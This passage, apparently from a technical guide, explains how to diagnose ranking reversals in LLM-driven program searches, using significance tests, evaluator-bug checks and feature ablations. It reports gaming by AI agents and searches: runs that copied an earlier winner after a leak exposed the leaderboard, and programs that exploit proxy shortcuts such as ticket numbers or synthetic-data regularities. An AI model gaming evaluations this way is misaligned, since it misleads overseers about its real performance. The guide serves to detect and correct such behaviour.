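| Original | 9.6 | 88.4 | 73.2 |
| Cover every branch | 11.3 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| Catch other LLMs' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7 | 65.2 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they caught real wrong programs, rejected most of the wrong programs that 750 rejected. Tests chosen to cover every branch helped much less, because a test can run a line of code without showing that the line is wrong. For example, if a single line implements the full leap-year rule, a test for 2024 runs that line without checking the exception for century years.

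Comparing survivors cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Ten programs that all use "divisible by 4" give the same answer for every year. CodeT, a method that Ahmed and Shinnar describe, generates many programs and tests and picks a program by how well the two agree, so it could find high agreement on the short rule and choose it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* similarly warns that adding more LLM judges with shared blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Mutants help because they do not depend on which programs the search produced. Deleting the century exception from the full rule creates the short rule, and a suite that catches this mutant must include a year such as 1900.

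## Finding out why a ranking changed

Suppose program B led program A on the public set, but A leads on the private set or in live use. The company needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, more data helps if the ranking changed by chance, but not if B relies on a shortcut. The company can look for the cause in four steps.

1. Rule out chance, including luck that the search itself selected.
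2. Check the evaluator for faults on both sets of data.
3. Change the suspect feature on the same items, keep the right answers, and score both programs again.
4. If that does not explain the reversal, look for other differences between the data sets, and check whether the new data left any room to improve.

Checking in this order saves work because a lead that was only luck needs no further explanation, and a scoring bug can look like any of the other causes.

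### Is the lead larger than chance?

Suppose A labels 430 of the 500 private messages correctly and B labels 412, so A leads by 3.6 percentage points. Both are right on 390 messages and both are wrong on 48. Only A is right on 40, and only B is right on 22.

The 438 messages on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which program is better, so the test uses only the other 62. If the programs were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, divides the lead by its standard error:

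z = (40 − 22) / √(40 + 22) = 18 / 7.87 = 2.29

Chance alone would produce a lead this large, in either direction, about 2.2% of the time (p = 0.022). An exact binomial test gives about 3%. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 6.7 points, so A is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

Pairing makes a large difference here. If the company treated 86.0% and 82.4% as scores from two separate samples, the same lead would have p = 0.12. That calculation counts the varying difficulty of the messages as noise, although both programs were tested on the same messages.

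The result is weaker evidence if A and B are one of many pairs compared. Five finalists form ten pairs, and if all ten comparisons were independent and all five programs equally good, at least one pair would have p below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If A against B had the smallest of ten p-values, the corrected value would be 0.22. With 20 finalists, which form 190 pairs, a pair that disagrees on 62 messages would need a split of about 46 to 16 for its corrected p-value to fall below 0.05. The company needs no correction if it chose to compare A and B before it saw any private scores.

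Resampling serves the same purpose when scores are not simply right or wrong. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) compared small language models that choose an answer from a fixed list. The study drew 2,000 random samples of the test requests, scored every model on each sample, and recorded how much each lead varied. It kept questions from the same request together because their errors are related. At the helpdesk, ten messages about the same fault should stay together for the same reason. Stekel also resampled whole tasks, which gives a wider interval because it accounts for variation across other tasks of the same kind.

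A's private lead alone does not show that the ranking changed. If B alone was right on 45 of the 1,000 public messages and A alone on 35, B led by 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.9. A's lead then changed by 4.6 points from the public set to the private set, with a standard error of 1.8 (p is about 0.01). But the search kept B because of its public score, so luck may have inflated that score.

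If a ranking really does reverse on private messages from the old export, the cause is probably adaptive overfitting, because the ticket-number shortcut can reverse a ranking only on data from another source.

Comparing two search systems requires repeated runs as well as enough test items. *AgenticEvolve* ran three systems five times each with each of three LLMs. On a job-scheduling task, two of the systems swapped order between the evaluation instances and new instances with two of the LLMs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one system led by 0.003 on the evaluation instances and trailed by 0.008 on the new ones. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the same system trailed by 0.003 and then led by 0.021. The standard error of these differences is about 0.04, so chance could account for both reversals. Five runs per system are also close to the minimum, because the smallest p-value a rank test can give is 0.008 with five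 runs each and 0.10 with three.

### Is the evaluator at fault?

The company should first score the same program twice on the same data. If the scores differ, the evaluator is noisy. Next, the company should check that both data sets went through the same scoring code, that every part of the score uses the intended scale, and that no program crashed or timed out on only one set.

A scale error decided the winner of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, in which teams improved LLM agents for industrial maintenance. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, give the formula for a team's score on each of the two tracks:

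C = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × text-match score

The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the text-match score ran from 0 to 1, so it counted for almost nothing instead of the intended 10%. The winning team led by 0.227 points overall. If the text-match score had been on the same scale as the others, the second team would have won by 0.126. Equal weights for the two tracks would also have put the second team first. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weight without changing any agent's behaviour, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

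Different scoring rules can also create a false reversal. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) used LLM agents to write programs that find motifs, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins attach. The best-known of these programs, DALE, scored 0.891 on 53 data sets under one scoring rule and about 0.868 on the same data under another. A later program scored 0.877 under the second rule, so it is ahead of DALE when both are scored the same way, but it looks worse if its score is compared with DALE's 0.891.

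Leaks are also worth checking for. An audit of the same study found that two runs had submitted identical copies of an earlier winner after a temporary leak let them read the study's leaderboard. Smith deleted every run from the affected period. A simple search for identical programs in supposedly independent runs would find such cases.

### Changing the suspect feature

If the reversal remains after these checks, the company needs to find a feature that might be the shortcut. The audit of the public data may already have identified one. If not, the company can use the programs stored during the search. It scores the winner's ancestors on both data sets, finds the edit after which the two scores diverge, and reads what that edit changed.

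Finding out why a ranking changed usually takes few evaluations, because few of the programs in a search lead to the winner. Pelleriti and colleagues collected the records of 121 searches in a data set called EvoTrace. On its programming-contest problems, each run made about 100 programs, but the chain of parents from the winner back to the starting program had a median length of only four.

Suppose the company suspects the ticket number, and that M, the mixed program, beat the general program G on the 500 private messages but lost to it in live use. The company copies the private messages and replaces every ticket number that begins with 9 with an ordinary one. M's correct answers fall from 493 to 433, while G's stay at 460, so M goes from leading by 33 messages to trailing by 27. Only the ticket numbers changed, so they must be the cause of the reversal.

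The company should also make a control edit, such as changing only the last digit of each number. This should not change either program's score. If it does, the edit is disturbing something else, perhaps the link between two messages about the same fault.

If the real edit has no effect, M may be using the same information from another source, such as the row order. The company should therefore change the ticket number and the row order together before it rules out the ticket number.

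The test needs to compare scores, not just answers. Stekel changed the order of the options in 3,841 multiple-choice questions. Six Crivo models, which read all the options together, changed between 12% and 23% of their answers. An older DeBERTa-based classifier changed 2%, and a model that reads each option separately changed none. This shows that the Crivo models' answers depend on the order of the options. But their scores, and so their ranking, would stay the same if as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

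### Other shifts and a lack of room

The ticket number may explain only part of the reversal. Suppose 25% of live messages are urgent, compared with 40% in the export. The shortcut now always answers "routine", so it would be right on 75% of live messages instead of 60%. The company can allow for this by giving each urgent private message a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and each routine one a weight of 0.75/0.60 = 1.25.

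| Data | M | G | M's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages as exported | 0.986 | 0.920 | +6.6 |
| With ordinary ticket numbers | 0.866 | 0.920 | −5.4 |
| Also weighted to 25% urgent | 0.911 | 0.920 | −0.9 |
| 2,000 labeled live messages | 0.908 | 0.919 | −1.1 |

Losing the ticket-number clue reduces M's lead by 12 points, and the lower share of urgent messages adds 4.5. Together, these two changes predict the live result almost exactly, so the company has little reason to look for a third cause. The live lead has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so M and G may be equally accurate on the current mix. However, most of M's errors are urgent messages misclassified as routine, which may matter more than average accuracy.

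Splitting the test items can also show where a lead comes from. Stekel compared the Crivo models with the DeBERTa classifier on 209 tasks. Two of the Crivo models beat the classifier by 4.9 and 5.9 points, despite being much smaller. An audit then separated the 145 tasks whose sources did not appear in Crivo's training data. On these, the two models did at least as well as the classifier but were no longer clearly ahead. Familiar sources may account for some of their advantage.

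A ranking may also change because some models used more computing in training than others. In another of Stekel's experiments, models that read each option separately beat models that read the options together by 5.8 points after the same number of training steps, but by 2.8 points with roughly equal computing. The lead also depended on the starting model. It disappeared when Stekel started both kinds from a plain encoder, which had no earlier training in ranking answers.

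Program searches have a similar problem with constants, such as the number of attempts a program makes before it stops. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned only the constants in programs taken from the middle of mathematical searches, using 24 evaluations for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final winner of its search. One search had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning an earlier program from that search raised the score to 0.886. Two search systems could therefore swap places in a ranking only because one produced programs with more constants worth tuning. Tuning both finalists with the same budget would test whether this had happened.

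Finally, a program may lose its lead because the new data leave no room for improvement. Gallego found two kernel wins that failed only because the hidden setting allowed no further speed-up. The planning track of the CODS challenge had a similar limit on its public data, where the top score was 72.73%. A submission equivalent to the organisers' starter template reached that score, and so did one with a prompt about 12 times as long. A tie on such a test is weak evidence of how the programs would do on a harder one.

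### EvoTrace: large gaps of unknown cause

Few papers that report a reversal fully explain it. In EvoTrace, programs whose public scores had risen showed both large gains and large losses on the private AtCoder tests. The table shows the five problems with the largest changes, measured in rating points from the starting program to the program with the best public score.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
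|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | no result | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

The ahc024 result favors OpenEvolve, but OpenEvolve lost even more on ahc046, and ShinkaEvolve had the largest gain of all on ahc015. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that overfitting depends more on the problem than on the search system. The evidence for this is thin, since three of the nine private losses across all ten problems were on ahc027 and no other problem had more than one.

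Chance could explain many of these results. Six of the nine losses were smaller than 70 points, and the table has only one result for each system on each problem. Another run would probably produce a different program. When the researchers reran the exact prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each, the LLM almost never wrote the same program again, and the typical new program had 76% of the original's score.

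The number of affected systems is also uncertain. The paper's own table of counts implies that three systems, not two, overfitted on at least 30% of their problems: EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6.

The loss of 1,610 points is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show what caused it. A shortcut is possible, but nobody tested for one by changing a feature of the contest inputs and scoring the program again. A good first step would be to compare ShinkaEvolve's starting program with its winner case by case. If the winner crashes or runs out of time on a few private cases, the cause is a fault in the program. If it scores slightly worse on nearly all of them, the search probably tuned it too closely to the public cases.

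### CODS 2025: too few scenarios to tell

In the execution track of the CODS challenge, teams wrote the code that carries out an agent's plan. Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.13 (p = 0.71) between the public and hidden scores of 13 entries. They conclude that the public scores carry no information about hidden performance.

The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. Each score comes from only 11 scenarios, so the 13 entries had just five different public scores, and a score near 54% has a standard error of about 15 points. Even if the entries' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the same order on both sets, noise of this size would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.3. With 13 entries, the observed correlation is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.5.

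The individual reversals are equally uncertain. The public leader fell from eight of 11 scenarios (72.73%) to five (45.45%). A difference at least this large between two sets of 11 would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Two other teams rose from five scenarios to seven.

The hidden scenarios also involved kinds of equipment that the public ones did not, so a real shift in the test material may also have changed the order. No one has separated the two causes or tested for a shortcut. In the planning track, which used the same number of scenarios, the correlation across 20 entries was 0.69, although hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. A ranking can stay largely the same even when scores clearly drop, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

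The organisers could learn more by running the same 13 entries on many more scenarios, some with familiar equipment and some with new. The challenge used 11 of 141 public scenarios in its first phase, so 130 were left. Teams may have practised on those, but running the entries on them would still show whether the original order was luck.

### The Little Scientist: a strong suspicion

The collapse in *The Little Scientist* is harder to attribute to chance. The agents' programs received a proxy score, a substitute for the full test that takes less computation, from 15 synthetic data sets. The full test used real DNA for 53 proteins. It measured how often a program's motif gives a higher score to a sequence the protein binds than to a random one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

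In one run, an early program scored 0.816 on the full test and a later one scored 0.844. The search kept raising the proxy score, but the final program scored 0.699 on the full test. Smith reports this as the steepest fall within any run, so it is not typical, but it is large compared with the uncertainty of the test. When Smith compared DALE with an established tool on the same 53 data sets, a lead of 0.028 had a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.046.

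The run's proxy score is a clue because it reached 1.019, although the underlying accuracy measure can't exceed 1. A speed bonus mentioned in the search's diagnostics may explain the excess, but a value like this is always a reason to read the scoring code. In other runs, winners with proxy scores near 1 either scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on the full test or found no motif in real DNA.

The program with the best proxy score can do badly on the full test even without repeated adaptation. Smith asked the LLM for 114 programs one at a time, without showing it any earlier scores, and the top proxy scorer again did badly on the full test. Picking the top scorer from a larger group therefore made the expected full-test result worse. This effect depended on one unusual program and did not occur among 83 programs from a different prompt.

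The proxy also gave a misleading ranking of two sets of agent instructions. The long set required the agent to follow the steps of the scientific method, from hypothesis to review of the result. The short set gave it only the problem, the scoring interface, the starting program and its last attempt. Averaged over ten runs each, the short instructions scored 0.088 higher on the proxy. On the full held-out test, however, the best program from the short instructions scored 0.874 and the best from the long ones 0.877. A single request without any search had produced a program that scored 0.876, so neither set of instructions brought a real gain.

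Some programs therefore probably exploited a regularity of the synthetic data. The gap in scores doesn't prove this, because the two tests differ in several ways and Smith did not change them one at a time. A simple experiment would be to keep the planted motifs in the synthetic data, change one property of the surrounding sequence, such as its mix of the four DNA letters, and score the 0.844 and 0.699 programs again. If only the later program's score drops sharply, that property is the shortcut it relied on.

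### Rankings that held

The same questions apply when a ranking holds on new data. *AgenticEvolve* compared its full system, in which an LLM agent can run its own experiments between evaluations, with the same system without experiments and with OpenEvolve. On the unseen OR1 bin-packing instances, the full system's programs used between 2.9% and 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the LLM. The other two systems averaged between 5.0% and 5.6% more. The full system led on every unseen set for both bin packing and scheduling, with all three LLMs, and every 95% interval for its lead excluded zero.

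Chance and overfitting to particular instances are therefore poor explanations for the lead. But all the unseen bin-packing instances had the same range of item sizes as the evaluation instances, and the new scheduling tests used new jobs but the same five conditions. The agents also knew how the instances were made, because this was in the task description.

One of the programs relied on the minimum item size. Items had sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin held 150. The agent generated 400 sequences of its own and found that gaps smaller than 20, which no item could fill, caused 58% of the waste. It then wrote a rule that avoids such gaps, and the excess on the hidden instances fell from 6.6% to 5.4%. The rule is useful if real items are never smaller than 20. If some have a size of 10, they can fill some of those gaps, and the rule avoids them unnecessarily. Running the finalists on items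 from 5 to 100 would show how much of the lead depends on the minimum size.

The three smallest Crivo models also led their size range on a public leaderboard's private tests, which their developer could not see. Stekel had less success with home-made tests, which came from the same pool as the training data and overestimated every model's private score.

Stekel also built Prumo, a program of fixed rules with no training, to find out what produces high scores on the leaderboard. On private tests of the same skills as the public ones, Prumo matched the smallest Crivo model. On outside benchmarks, it scored close to chance. Rules that suit the leaderboard's format can thus solve part of it, on the private tests as well as the public ones. The single-property rules from the company's audit can be used the same way. If one does well on the private set, a ranking that holds there is weak evidence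 of general ability.

### What to do next

Once the company knows the cause, it should expand the public set to include the kind of case that failed, so that the next search scores programs on it. DALE's development is a useful model. The search used 15 data sets: five on which an earlier version did worse than the established tool, five on which it did better, and five to check that results stayed stable. The second group protects against a search that fixes the failures but breaks what already worked.

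Researchers can't use the cases that guided a search to test the winner. All 15 data sets that guided this search were also among the 132 in DALE's main comparison, so Smith repeated the comparison without them. DALE's average fell from 0.842 to 0.837, but its lead grew from 0.039 to 0.040, so the ranking did not depend on those 15 data sets.

The same applies to the helpdesk's private set after the diagnosis. The company can move its 500 messages into the public set and draw a new private set from recent live messages, including enough unsorted urgent ones to expose the old fault.

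The last repair is to change the evaluator. Smith's first search scored its programs on 12 synthetic profiles and stalled after 236 versions, partly because success on those profiles did not correspond to success on real DNA. Smith then switched to 15 real data sets, and the next search produced DALE. Four other things changed at the same time, including the agent's instructions and the feedback it received, so the switch to real data may only partly explain the result.

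The helpdesk can use its measurements from the diagnosis to make its evaluator more realistic. If the evaluator uses ordinary ticket numbers and counts urgent messages as 25% of the total, it predicts that G will lead M by 0.9 points, close to the 1.1-point lead in live use. Each time the company puts a new program into service, it should record the evaluator's prediction beside the program's accuracy on a fresh sample of labeled live messages. When the two differ by more than chance would explain, the company should correct the evaluator before the next search.
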